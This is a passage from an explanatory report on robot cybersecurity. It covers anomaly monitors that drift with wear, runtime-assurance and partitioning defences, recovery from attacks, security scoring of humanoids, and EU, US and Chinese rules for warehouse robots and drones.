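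According to the abstract, the method detected attacks earlier and raised alarms more often than every method it was compared with, especially for the smallest deviations. The three comparison methods were versions of the same system with one or both of its main parts replaced by simpler or more conventional ones, so the result doesn't show that the method outperforms other teams' detectors. The method also may not work on the warehouse arm, which reaches for a different box each time and so has no fixed cycle to average.

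The monitor's threshold allows false alarms in 0.5% of normal frames. A cycle has about 634 frames and takes 21 seconds, so an operator should expect about three false alarms in each normal cycle. The operator would therefore have to wait for a cluster of alarms before stopping the arm.

Wear can also make the camera and the joint sensors disagree. Many arms measure a joint's angle at the motor, before the gears. The 0.1 degrees of gear play in the earlier example lets the hand move 1.4 millimetres without the motor turning, which is close to the smallest attack in this test. An alarm could therefore mean that someone is replaying old data, that the gears are worn, or that someone has bumped the camera.

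### When normal keeps changing

A monitor that learns normal behaviour from a new robot will still be comparing the robot with that baseline years later, when it is old. *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-Based Anomaly Detection for Under-Constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (Garrido, Silva-Muñiz and colleagues, 2025) found that a baseline can become outdated within a few hours. In the experiment, a robot held a platform still on four cables while a fan occasionally blew at it. The monitor had to detect the wind using only the torque of the motors that kept the cables tight.

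At the start of each session, the monitor learned the normal pattern from a short calibration and set its alarm limit at the largest deviation in that period. The team compared this fixed version with one that updated its model, and with a simple limit on the strength of the torque signal. The table gives results from 14 tests, most lasting 12 hours.

| Monitor | Wind detected | Normal operation recognised, average | Normal operation recognised, worst test |
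|---|---|---|---|
| Simple limit | 29.6% | 60.2% | 4.8% |
| Fixed model | 100% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Updated model | 100% | 95.4% | 72.7% |

The fixed model detected all the wind, but it raised an alarm for nearly half the time when there was no wind. In one test without wind, it classified only 15.1% of the session as normal, while the updated model classified all of it as normal. In two other tests, the figures were 36.9% and 18.7% for the fixed model and 99.4% in both for the updated model.

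The drift happened in a laboratory kept at about 20 °C. Garrido and colleagues suggest that temperature, humidity or changes in the motors caused it, but they did not measure wear. The study is strong evidence that this kind of fixed model can go out of date within hours. It doesn't show that updating the model is secure, because it used a fan rather than an attacker trying to avoid detection.

The monitor updates its model when the average deviation is between 75% and 100% of the alarm limit, on the assumption that a deviation of this size is strong evidence that normal behaviour has shifted slightly. This is reasonable for drift, but an attacker who causes a deviation in that range can make the monitor learn it as normal.

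The trade-off is easy to calculate for a simpler monitor that compares the wheel's distance error with a baseline and, once a day, moves the baseline a fraction *α* of the way toward the latest error. If the error grows by *c* each day, the baseline eventually lags it by *c*/*α*. The monitor raises no alarm while this gap is below its limit *τ*, so steady growth slower than *ατ* per day does not trigger it.

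With *α* at 0.1 and *τ* at 0.5%, the monitor accepts growth of up to 0.05 percentage points a day. A tyre that loses 1% of its radius in six months changes by about 0.006 points a day and causes no alarm, as intended. But an attacker who changes the stored radius by 0.04 points a day also goes undetected and reaches 1% in 25 days. A fixed baseline with the same limit would detect the attacker after 13 days, but it would also trigger an alarm for the ordinary tyre after three months, and the alarm would continue until someone replaced the tyre or reset the baseline.

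An operator can use both the adaptive baseline, to detect sudden changes, and a fixed limit, say 2%, on the total change since someone last measured the wheel. The attacker could still cause an error of up to 2%, but a larger one would trigger an inspection. This works only if the monitor receives true data. In simulations of a pendulum, a self-driving car and a drone, Khazraei and colleagues found that false sensor data could cause large errors while the residual stayed below the alarm limit. An attacker who falsifies the feedback, as in the covert attacks on control loops, avoids both checks unless a landmark or another independent measurement exposes the error.

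People also get used to alarms. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) warned in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* that harmless faults cause many false alarms, which overload operators and reduce their trust in the robot. They proposed software that learns which alarms an operator dismisses and suppresses similar ones. This could make a monitor much more usable, but if the operator dismisses the first signs of a slow attack as wear, the software may hide the later ones.

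Gupta and colleagues also pointed out that any definition of normal rests on assumptions about the surroundings. Their example is a robot designed for flat floors that suddenly has to drive on a slope. Similarly, the warehouse robot's wheels might slip more after someone polishes the floor. A monitor that records only the wheels would report a change in the robot, although only the floor had changed.

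### Does the speed of a change reveal its cause?

Tyres wear slowly, while an intruder can change a setting in a second, so a monitor could treat sudden changes as attacks and slow ones as wear. *BALLAST*, the October 2026 study of a simulated water plant, uses this kind of rule. Its safety check relies on a learned model of the plant, and an attacker might corrupt the model's training data. The study therefore adds a second check, based on physics, that tests whether the change in a tank's volume equals inflow minus outflow.

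If the model's predictions match the sensor readings but the water volumes don't balance, the system concludes that someone has manipulated the sensor data and that the model has learned from it. If the volumes balance but the predictions don't match the readings, the model must be wrong. The system then raises an alarm only if the mismatch appeared within an hour, and treats one that developed over weeks as a maintenance problem. In 100 trials, the two rules together reduced the success rate of attacks on the model's data from 78.5% to 12.1%.

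The study didn't test whether these rules mistake real wear for an attack, a gap the paper acknowledges. It simulated wear by altering only the learned model, which the physics check doesn't use, so that check had nothing to detect.

The monitor may well mistake wear for an attack. The physics check assumes that the pump moves 1.8 cubic metres an hour and tolerates a mismatch of 0.35. A worn pump that had lost a fifth of its flow, or 0.36, would exceed that limit without any attack. If the learned model had meanwhile adapted to the worn pump, it would agree with the sensors while the physics check failed, and the first rule treats that pattern as manipulation.

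The simulated wear did affect other parts of the system. With several parts degraded at once, the plant left its safe range five times in 50 runs, compared with none when the model was accurate. The detection rate for an intruder's attempts to map the network fell from 94.2% to 78.3%; this rate does not include physical attacks. The researchers also exclude an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings and command records together so that the amounts of water still balance.

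On the warehouse robot, the speed of a change would be a useful clue but a poor rule, because both causes can be fast or slow:

| | Within an hour | Over weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Wear or maintenance | a belt skips a tooth, or a technician fits a new wheel | a tyre loses thickness |
| Attack | someone changes the stored radius by 1% at once | someone changes it slightly every day |

### Weighing several clues

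Wear affects every robot and attacks are presumably rare, so even a suspicious clue may leave wear as the more likely explanation. Bayes' rule shows how to combine clues:

odds of an attack after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue in an attack ÷ chance of the clue with wear)

Suppose that for every 1,000 robots with a 1% distance error from wear, one other robot has the same error because of an attack. The operator of a robot with this error finds that its stored wheel radius doesn't match the settings log. If this mismatch occurs in 80% of attacks and in 1% of wear cases, because technicians sometimes forget to record a change, the odds of an attack rise from 1 to 1,000 to 80 to 1,000, which is a probability of only about 7%.

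The operator next measures the wheel and finds that the tyre isn't worn. If that result occurs in 90% of attacks and in 2% of wear cases, because of measuring mistakes, it multiplies the odds of an attack by 45 and raises the probability to about 78%. All these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two clues are independent. Real figures would be hard to get because few attacks on robots have been documented.

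Comparing robots across a fleet can also help tell an attack from wear. Tyres wear at different rates depending on load and distance, so if 20 robots develop the same 1% error on the same day, wear is a very unlikely cause. Someone may have attacked the fleet service, or the maker may have sent out an update with a wrong value. The update's signature and the maker's records could help distinguish these two causes.

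An attacker can make a tyre wear faster, for example by sending the robot on needless trips. The tyre is then really worn and the settings are correct, so an inspection of the wheel will suggest ordinary wear. To detect the attack, the operator would have to compare the wear with the distance driven, and the distance with the jobs customers ordered. The order records should come from a system other than the fleet service, in case the attacker controls that service.

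The operator doesn't need to know the cause before moving the robot away from people. But it is worth copying the settings and logs and keeping the worn parts before anyone repairs it, because reinstalling the software and fitting new tyres may fix the robot and destroy the evidence.

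## Which defences protect the whole robot?

A robot has to be able to stop whether a fault comes from a worn part or an attacker, even one who controls its main computer. Defences for the whole robot therefore assume that some part will fail, and they limit the effects of that failure.

### A separate way to stop

An independent safety channel has its own sensor, processor and way of cutting power to the motors. The warehouse robot's scanner and wired stop form such a channel, so an attacker would need more than root access to the main computer to keep the motors running when someone enters the protective field.

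The channel is less independent than it looks, because the navigation software uses the same scanner. A laser that hid a person from the scanner could cause both to miss that person. A pressure-sensitive bumper would still work, but only after the robot had touched someone.

A shared update key is just as dangerous. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over the main computer and an independent 10% chance of taking over the safety processor, which gives a 1% chance of taking over both. If both accept software signed with the same key, and the attacker has a 2% chance of stealing that key, the chance of taking over both rises to about 3%. Separate keys help, and so does a switch inside the robot that someone must turn before the safety processor accepts new software.

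The MiR100 warehouse robot shows how such a channel can fail unnoticed. Its safety controller had a default password, a flaw that INCIBE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-10276*, an attacker could disable the emergency stop while navigation kept working, which makes the attack hard to detect before an accident. Placing a box in the robot's path may not reveal the problem, because the navigation software would avoid the box anyway, so a test of the stop has to bypass navigation. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2020-10276* also lists products from another company, EasyRobotics, as affected, so the default password may have spread with the safety controller.

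### A simple controller in reserve

A safety channel that can only cut power is a poor fit for machines that fall when they lose it. The Simplex design instead hands control to a simpler program. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes its three parts:

- A complex controller does the normal work. It may contain an AI model, and nobody has to prove it safe.
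- A safety controller does much less, but is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively.
- A decision module chooses which of the two controls the machine.

Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to learned controllers. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives another example, Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

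The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one rule for when to switch. The module predicts what could happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If that could lead to an unsafe state, the module switches immediately.

On the warehouse robot, the safety controller could simply brake. From 1.5 metres per second, the loaded robot needs 1.05 metres to stop, and it travels another 7.5 centimetres during one 50-millisecond navigation cycle. The module must therefore switch to braking when a stationary person is about 1.13 metres away. If the person is walking toward the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they cover two metres before it stops, so the module has to switch at 3.13 metres.

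These distances are correct only if the scanner's readings are. In the 2018 drone design, both controllers receive the same sensor data, so one false reading can mislead both. The original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers and the decision module run on one computer, an attacker with root access can switch off the decision module. *S3A* (2012), which uses Simplex against malware, moves the safety controller and decision module to a separate chip.

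| What goes wrong | Wired stop | Simplex on the main computer | Simplex on a separate chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation software steers at a person | stops the robot | stops the robot | stops the robot |
| Attacker has root access to the main computer | stops the robot | can fail | stops the robot |
| Shared scanner misses the person | fails | fails | fails |
| Thief has an update key that every processor accepts | can fail | can fail | can fail |
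| Brakes are worn | may stop too late | may stop too late | may stop too late |

### Keeping the camera away from the motors

Privilege separation gives each program only the access it needs. SROS2 can do this for messages, but an attacker with root access can get around it by stealing keys or writing to the motor connection directly. A stronger version divides the computer into partitions, each with its own memory. A small program called a kernel controls which partitions can exchange messages and which devices they can use. An attacker who gains root access inside the camera partition can then control the camera but can't reach the motors.

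The best evidence comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, engineers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code in a small drone, using methods that make it possible to prove mathematically that software meets its specification. They then applied the approach to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. A team of hired hackers had quickly taken over the helicopter's flight-control computer before the changes, but couldn't do so in six weeks of trying afterwards. DARPA then gave them access to the camera partition, and they still couldn't get out of it, on the ground or in flight with two test pilots on board.

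Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) adds that the in-flight attack also used a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe flight. This is unusually good evidence, because the hackers started inside a real machine and the same helicopter had failed the earlier test. But DARPA is judging its own programme, and six weeks is short compared with a robot's working life.

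Separation also doesn't stop a hijacked component from sending false data over a connection it is allowed to use. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the helicopter's camera can lock onto a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the aircraft can then circle that point. A hijacked camera could presumably send false coordinates. In the warehouse, a hijacked camera program could report a box where a packer is standing, so the arm's controller needs its own limits on speed and position, whatever the camera reports.

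### Returning to a known state

A robot that survives an attack still has to get rid of the intruder. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, do this by restarting the computer before an attacker has time to cause damage:

1. A separate hardware timer forces a restart.
2. The computer loads clean software from read-only memory, with its network and debug connections switched off.
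3. A safety controller steadies the machine. Meanwhile, the computer calculates how long an attacker with full control would need to bring the machine to a state from which the safety controller couldn't rescue it. This calculation includes the time the next restart takes.
4. The computer sets the timer accordingly, which it can do only once per restart, and then reopens its connections.

The method relies on heavy things taking time to move. Abdi and colleagues tested it with emulated attacks on a small laboratory helicopter with two motors. The helicopter could run for at most 1.23 seconds between restarts, and each restart took 0.39 seconds. They calculated that its normal controller would be available 64.3% of the time. For a simulated warehouse heating system, which changes slowly, the longest safe interval between restarts was about an hour and 44 minutes, and availability was 99.9%.

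The warehouse robot is a harder case than the building around it. Abdi and colleagues assume that a computer running embedded Linux takes ten seconds to restart, during which the motors keep following their last command. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would travel 15 metres in that time. It could restart safely while parked at its charger, or anywhere if its motor drives stopped when they no longer received commands. But restarting doesn't repair the flaw that let the attacker in, and the method assumes that the sensor readings are accurate.

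False sensor data needs a different kind of recovery. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) presents DeLorean, which identifies the sensors an attacker has compromised and ignores only those. It replaces their readings with estimates based on data recorded before the attack. The table compares DeLorean's percentage of successful missions with those of two earlier methods. PID-Piper uses a learned model to correct the commands, and LQR-O ignores every sensor as soon as it detects an attack.

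| Sensor types attacked | PID-Piper, simulated | LQR-O, simulated | DeLorean, simulated | DeLorean, real vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 82 | 88 | 80–90 |
| 5 (all) | 0 | 82 | 82 | 80 |

The real vehicles were three drones and a rover. None crashed, and the average success rate was 92.5%. But a mission counted as successful if the vehicle ended up within ten metres of its destination, which in a warehouse could be several aisles away. The tests had no obstacles, and the attacks were errors that the team added to the sensor data in software. A slow attack on GPS alone could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds, long enough for the warehouse robot to drive more than 20 metres. The results are therefore good evidence that a drone using DeLorean can survive false readings in open air, but they don't show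 much about how well it would protect a robot working among people.

Correcting a drone's estimate of its position may not be enough to prevent a crash. In one simulated GPS attack in *SpecGuard* (2024), a drone with reconstructed sensor data crashed because it kept using its ordinary controller, while one that also had a recovery controller survived. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) warns that a learned recovery controller may also be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

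### One argument for safety and security

Each of these defences depends on assumptions that another team may control. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe. A security case is a similar argument that it is acceptably protected against attacks. The warehouse robot's safety case might include the argument that the scanner stops the robot before it reaches a person, assuming nobody alters the protective field. The security case must then cover who can alter the field and how anyone would find out.

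*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) explains why safety and security engineers often misunderstand each other. Safety engineers usually calculate risk as the likelihood of a hazard times its severity. Security engineers also consider who might attack, what access they have and what the company could lose, including its secrets and reputation. Security engineers may therefore rate a flaw that exposes a secret production process as a high risk, while safety engineers see no risk in it.

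One approach lets the safety and security teams work separately but meet at agreed points to exchange information and settle conflicts. For example, the security team may want a password on the operator's tablet, while the safety team objects that a packer must be able to stop the robot at once. They could agree to let anyone stop the robot but require a password to restart it. The teams also need to meet about security updates, because an update may change the stopping distance used in the safety case.

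The agreed points make it less likely that each team leaves an assumption for another to check, but they don't guarantee that the analysis is correct. Gleirscher and colleagues caution that structured risk analysis is only as good as the person doing it. They also report that companies unsure how to justify letting people work close to robots fall back on fences and separation, which are effective but give up much of the benefit of robots that can work near people.

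### Scoring three humanoids

Surve and colleagues tried to measure how well defences cover a whole robot. From 530 search results, they selected 89 papers on the security of humanoids and related robots, and extracted 39 attacks and 35 defences. Six of the study's seven layers have equal numbers of attacks and defences, while decision-making has 11 attacks and 7 defences.

They emphasise that several sensor attacks have concrete countermeasures, but that few defences against attacks through speech, gestures and human trust have been validated in practice. Only a few of the papers examined an attack that crossed layers. Defences can also react too slowly. A humanoid's movement control often runs in cycles of less than ten milliseconds, while one intrusion-prevention system they cite took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to react on a real robot. In that time, the warehouse robot would travel up to 1.8 metres.

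Their scoring method, RISK-MAP, has four steps:

1. Multiply each attack's likelihood by its impact to get its severity.
2. Remove attacks that don't apply to the robot.
3. Rate how well each defence works against each attack, from 0 to 1, and multiply by how fully the robot implements it. The result is *ε*.
4. Combine the defences against each attack as 1 − (1 − *ε*₁)(1 − *ε*₂)…, and average the results over all attacks, giving severe attacks more weight.

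For example, a defence rated 0.75 that is half implemented has an *ε* of 0.375. Two such defences together give coverage of 1 − 0.625², or about 61%. This assumes they fail independently. If both depend on the same key and an attacker steals it, the real coverage may be zero.

Surve and colleagues gave Agility's Digit a security score of 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9% and SoftBank's Pepper 39.9%. They based the scores on public datasheets, official documents and a standard deployment scenario, and didn't attack the robots. They also ran 1,000 simulations, varying their inputs by up to 25%. These show how much small errors in judgement affect the scores, but not whether the robots have the defences their makers advertise. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can score higher because it has fewer features to attack. The scores are useful as a list of things for buyers to check, but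 Digit's score doesn't mean it would survive 79.5% of attacks.

### A contest for robot hackers

Attacking a robot provides evidence about its security that a datasheet can't. In August 2026, the security company VicOne ran a contest at DEF CON 34 with challenges involving AI models, perception, cloud services, robot communications and embedded computers. VicOne (2026) reports that 16 teams recorded 25 solves and only one advanced challenge, on cryptography and firmware, went unsolved. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) attributes the same figures to VicOne, so it doesn't confirm them independently. It adds that the event used two small robots, Reachy Mini and LeKiwi.

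VicOne doesn't give the number of challenges or failed attempts, so the 25 solves don't provide a success rate. Organisers also normally design such challenges to be solvable. The result shows that skilled people can break different layers of a robot, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial one.

VicOne used the findings to build a free add-on for NVIDIA's robot simulator and also sells a fuller assessment. Developers can use the add-on to test their own robot model against chosen attacks, such as a hijacked command or a manipulated image, without endangering anyone. This is a sensible early test, but a simulated robot won't have weaknesses such as a worn brake, a gyroscope that resonates with a particular sound or a safety controller still using its factory password unless somebody adds them to the model.

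### Does one maker have to control the whole stack?

A company that controls every layer of a robot can specify every interface, test the parts together and repair them without negotiating with suppliers, as Unitree did after UniBLEed. This control helps because attacks cross layers, but it may not be necessary for a robot to be secure.

But UniBLEed also showed that a company that controls the whole robot may still fail to check every interface, even though it has the opportunity. It can also repeat an error across its products, as Unitree did with the Wi-Fi set-up flaw that affected four of its models. Customers may have no way to inspect the design, so they depend on the company or on researchers willing to take a robot apart.

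Open software is easier for outsiders to examine, which is how researchers found the architectural flaws in SROS2. Using components from several suppliers can also keep one supplier's error from affecting every part of the robot. But it divides responsibility for security, and each company may expect another to change a default password.

What matters more than ownership is whether someone has verified what each important part must do. The warehouse operator makes none of the parts in this table but can check all of them:

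| Part | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | detects a leg anywhere in the protective field | move a test rod through the field |
| Safety settings | nobody can change them over the network | try to change them from a laptop |
| Stop circuit | loss of either scanner output cuts motor power | disconnect each output in turn |
| Brakes | stop the loaded robot from 1.5 m/s within 1.05 m | measure the distance |

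These checks don't prove that the scanner's internal software is free of flaws, and an operator usually can't inspect that software. The operator needs evidence from the supplier or an independent laboratory, and some suppliers won't provide it. A company that owns the design has an advantage if it uses its access to examine the software.

A small safety core takes less work to secure than the whole robot. If preventing a collision depended on 50 parts, each with an independent 99% chance of meeting its requirement, there would be about a 61% chance that all of them did. For a core of five parts, the chance would be about 95%. As long as the core worked, the AI model, the navigation software and the fleet service could all fail without the robot driving into someone. HACMS applied the same principle by leaving the camera software untrusted and proving that that software couldn't reach the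 flight controls.

The core has to include everything the stop depends on, such as the tyres, the floor and the process for changing the scanner's settings. It protects only against the harm engineers designed it to prevent. Even if the wheels stop perfectly, the arm can still swing a knife and the cameras can still film the packers, so the arm needs its own core and the recordings need ordinary data protection.

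## What do laws and standards require?

Whether a company has to provide any of these defences depends on where and when it sells the robot. The European Union has written detailed security rules for machines, but most don't yet apply to a robot sold there in December 2026.

Two laws matter most. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirmed this date after the latest amendment. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software or connect to other devices. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it also covers the remote data processing behind such products, so it would probably apply to a robot maker's fleet service.

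| Robot first sold in the EU | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act: security and updates | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | no | no | yes |
| March 2027 | yes | no | yes |
| January 2028 | yes | yes | yes |

A later change can turn a "no" into a "yes", but only if it is large enough to count as a substantial modification.

The Machinery Regulation also excludes aircraft, most household appliances, and machines specially designed for military or police use, so it doesn't protect owners of drones or robot vacuums against hijacking.

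### Who has to do what

The Machinery Regulation assigns duties based on what a company does. A robot arm with no particular task is "partly completed machinery", so its maker must meet the requirements relevant to the arm and supply assembly instructions. If a company combines the arm with a base, gripper and scanner and sells the result under its own name, it is the manufacturer of the whole robot. It must assess the risks of the combination and declare that the robot complies. This company is often the integrator, and it is legally responsible for problems in how the parts work together.

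| | Maker of a part | Integrator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | makes the part safe to build in | assesses and declares the whole robot | no design duties, unless it builds or substantially modifies a robot |
| Cyber Resilience Act | repairs and reports flaws | the same, for robots sold under its own name | none |
| ISO 10218:2025 | follows Part 1 | follows Part 2 | receives the information it needs to use and maintain the robot |
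| IEC 62443 | builds in security functions | configures them and separates networks | manages accounts, access and patches |

The operator's legal duties come mainly from workplace law. A 2009 EU directive requires employers to maintain work equipment and to inspect it regularly if it can deteriorate dangerously.

### Corruption and malicious interference

Two parts of the Machinery Regulation deal directly with attacks. The first, on protection against corruption, makes four main demands:

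- Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation.
- The maker must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The robot must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- The robot must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

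The second part requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. Nothing may prevent the robot from stopping after a stop command, and a lost wireless connection must not create a hazard. A log of interventions and of new safety software must cover the five years after each upload.

The MiR-100 would probably fail both parts, because the default password on its safety controller is a highly foreseeable weakness. It is much harder to judge whether a maker could reasonably foresee a chip that a state has altered to stay dormant for years. The Regulation doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable" or specify a level of attacker. If the state of the art doesn't allow a maker to meet every objective fully, the Regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible.

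Manufacturers usually make these judgements themselves. An outside body has to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The manufacturer of a scanner that detects people can avoid outside assessment by following official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A warehouse robot falls into neither category, so its manufacturer can assess it alone, even if an AI model directs the arm, as long as the model performs no safety function. Authorities can later demand the source code and order a recall. The manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that the robot meets EU rules, but the mark is not evidence that anyone has tried to hack the robot.

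### Reporting and updates

Part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents became mandatory on 11 September 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from the Irish cybersecurity agency, NCSC Ireland. The page says that "all entities" must report, but Article 14 of the Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, refers to manufacturers. They must notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first report of an exploited vulnerability is due within 24 hours, according to the security company Citadelo. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available.

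A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Most of the flaws described earlier wouldn't qualify, because researchers demonstrated them on their own robots. The Shark vacuum flaw exposed hundreds of thousands of machines, but without evidence of malicious use it wouldn't have triggered the reporting duty. The reports should therefore reveal more about attacks than about weaknesses nobody has used.

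From 11 December 2027, makers of new products must also repair flaws and provide security updates during a support period. The period must reflect how long people are expected to use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

Under European Commission guidance from July 2026, makers must keep reporting after support ends but no longer have to handle vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. If criminals are using a flaw in an old warehouse robot, its maker might therefore have to tell the authorities but not have to fix the flaw. The Act also doesn't require makers to search their old products for flaws, or operators to install the updates they receive.

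### International and Chinese standards

Standards give engineers more detail than laws do. They are normally voluntary, but following one can help a manufacturer show that it has complied with the law. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a standard can do this only after the EU has published a reference to it, and only for the requirements it covers.

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for robot applications. ISO (2025) describes Part 2 as covering the stages from design and integration through maintenance to disposal. The 2025 edition of Part 1 has a new clause on cybersecurity, numbered 5.2.16 according to the equipment maker IDEC. The American standards body ANSI notes that it covers cybersecurity only "to the extent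 that it applies to industrial robot safety". That clearly includes an attack that changes a robot arm's speed limit, but may not include copying the building's map.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) doesn't cover every robot in this report, either. It excludes consumer products, military robots and service robots that the public can reach, such as a humanoid that greets customers in a shop. The warehouse robot's driving base comes under a separate standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, so the integrator must reconcile two standards in one machine.

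IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides the work more clearly. The supplier has to develop the product securely and give it functions such as user accounts and signed updates. The integrator divides the network into zones, limits the connections between them and configures each product. The operator decides how much risk is acceptable and keeps the protection working. Each of the three would have had a task that could have prevented the attack on the MiR-100. The series grades protection from level 1, against casual or accidental misuse, to level 4, against skilled attackers with extensive resources. An operator can specify a level in a purchase contract, which is more useful than asking for a "secure" robot.

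China's GB/T 45502-2025 sets general information security requirements for service robots. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it binds a maker only if a law or contract refers to it. Warehouse robots appear as service robots in some statistics and as industrial equipment in others, so a maker that calls its warehouse robot industrial could argue that the standard doesn't apply.

### Country bans in the United States

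Some of the most prominent US drone rules depend on who made the drone or where. The American Security Drone Act, passed in December 2023, restricts federal agencies from buying drones from companies with certain ties to China. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and critical components to a list that blocks approval of new models. Models it had already approved could stay on sale.

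A ban of this kind can help prevent a maker or its government from abusing a remote connection like the tunnel in the Unitree Go1. It does not address carelessness by domestic makers, such as the missing login on the Vision 60, which comes from an American company. A ban can also remove a well-secured foreign product from the market while leaving a badly secured domestic one on sale.

Technical requirements address security flaws regardless of the maker's country. Since 2020, California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. For logins from outside the local network, the law accepts either a different password on every device or a requirement that users set a new one before first use. This would rule out a shared factory password for such logins. The law is far less detailed than the EU's rules. Control Design reported in 2025 that work was under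 way to adopt the new ISO 10218 as the American standard R15.06, which is also voluntary.

### Four tests for the European rules

The Machinery Regulation requires that external radiation not interfere with a machine's operation. Read literally, this covers sensor spoofing in which a laser hides a person from a warehouse robot's scanner, and the rule on malicious attempts may cover it too. But the Regulation doesn't specify a test for such an attack. The radiation rule fits some other attacks badly, since a mirror returns the scanner's own light, and sound that shakes a gyroscope isn't radiation in the usual sense. The Cyber Resilience Act protects the integrity of data, but this doesn't help when a sensor accurately records a false signal.

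If changing a stored calibration value could give the arm a false joint position and make it hit someone, that value is presumably critical data that the maker must protect. The robot must also record the change. However, the Regulation does not require a check that the new value is correct, so a technician's mistake could be properly recorded and still go undetected. The five-year log exists only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, and that rule does not entitle an operator or an injured packer to see it.

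Anyone who substantially modifies a robot after certification, for example through an update, takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. A change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

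Suppose an update makes a robot brake more gently, so that its scanner's protective field is now too short for it to stop in time. This change is dangerous, but it would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the maker planned it and enlarging the existing field to compensate arguably doesn't add a protective device. The maker must still ensure that the robots it continues to produce comply with the rules. For robots already in use, safety depends largely on whether the maker tells operators to measure the stopping distance again.

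**Wear over a long service life.** The Regulation covers ordinary wear fairly well. Materials must withstand fatigue, ageing, corrosion and abrasion, and the instructions must state which inspections are needed for safety and, where appropriate, when to replace worn parts. It doesn't mention attackers who speed up wear.

The time limits are a bigger weakness. The wheel bearing in the earlier example would last about 13 years, or until 2041 in a robot sold in January 2028. Security support for that robot could end in 2033 if the maker chose the minimum period, and the maker could discard the technical documents in 2038. A maker that expects 13 years of use would have trouble justifying five years of support, but the maker estimates the expected use itself, so buyers should ask for that estimate in writing.

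### Cost and repeated testing

Makers complain mainly about the cost of proving the same thing several times under such rules. A robot with an AI safety function could have faced separate assessments under the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act, as well as the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements.

The legislators accepted part of this objection. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble acknowledges that the machinery and AI rules might overlap and that late standards could significantly increase costs. The law removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself also simplifies compliance. A certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme can count as proof of meeting its rules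 on protection against corruption and on control systems, and one declaration can cover several laws.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece from August 2026, objects that this leaves workers with a two-year gap. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record of why. The worry is reasonable, but the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in other regulated products until 2 August 2028, so machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission is late.

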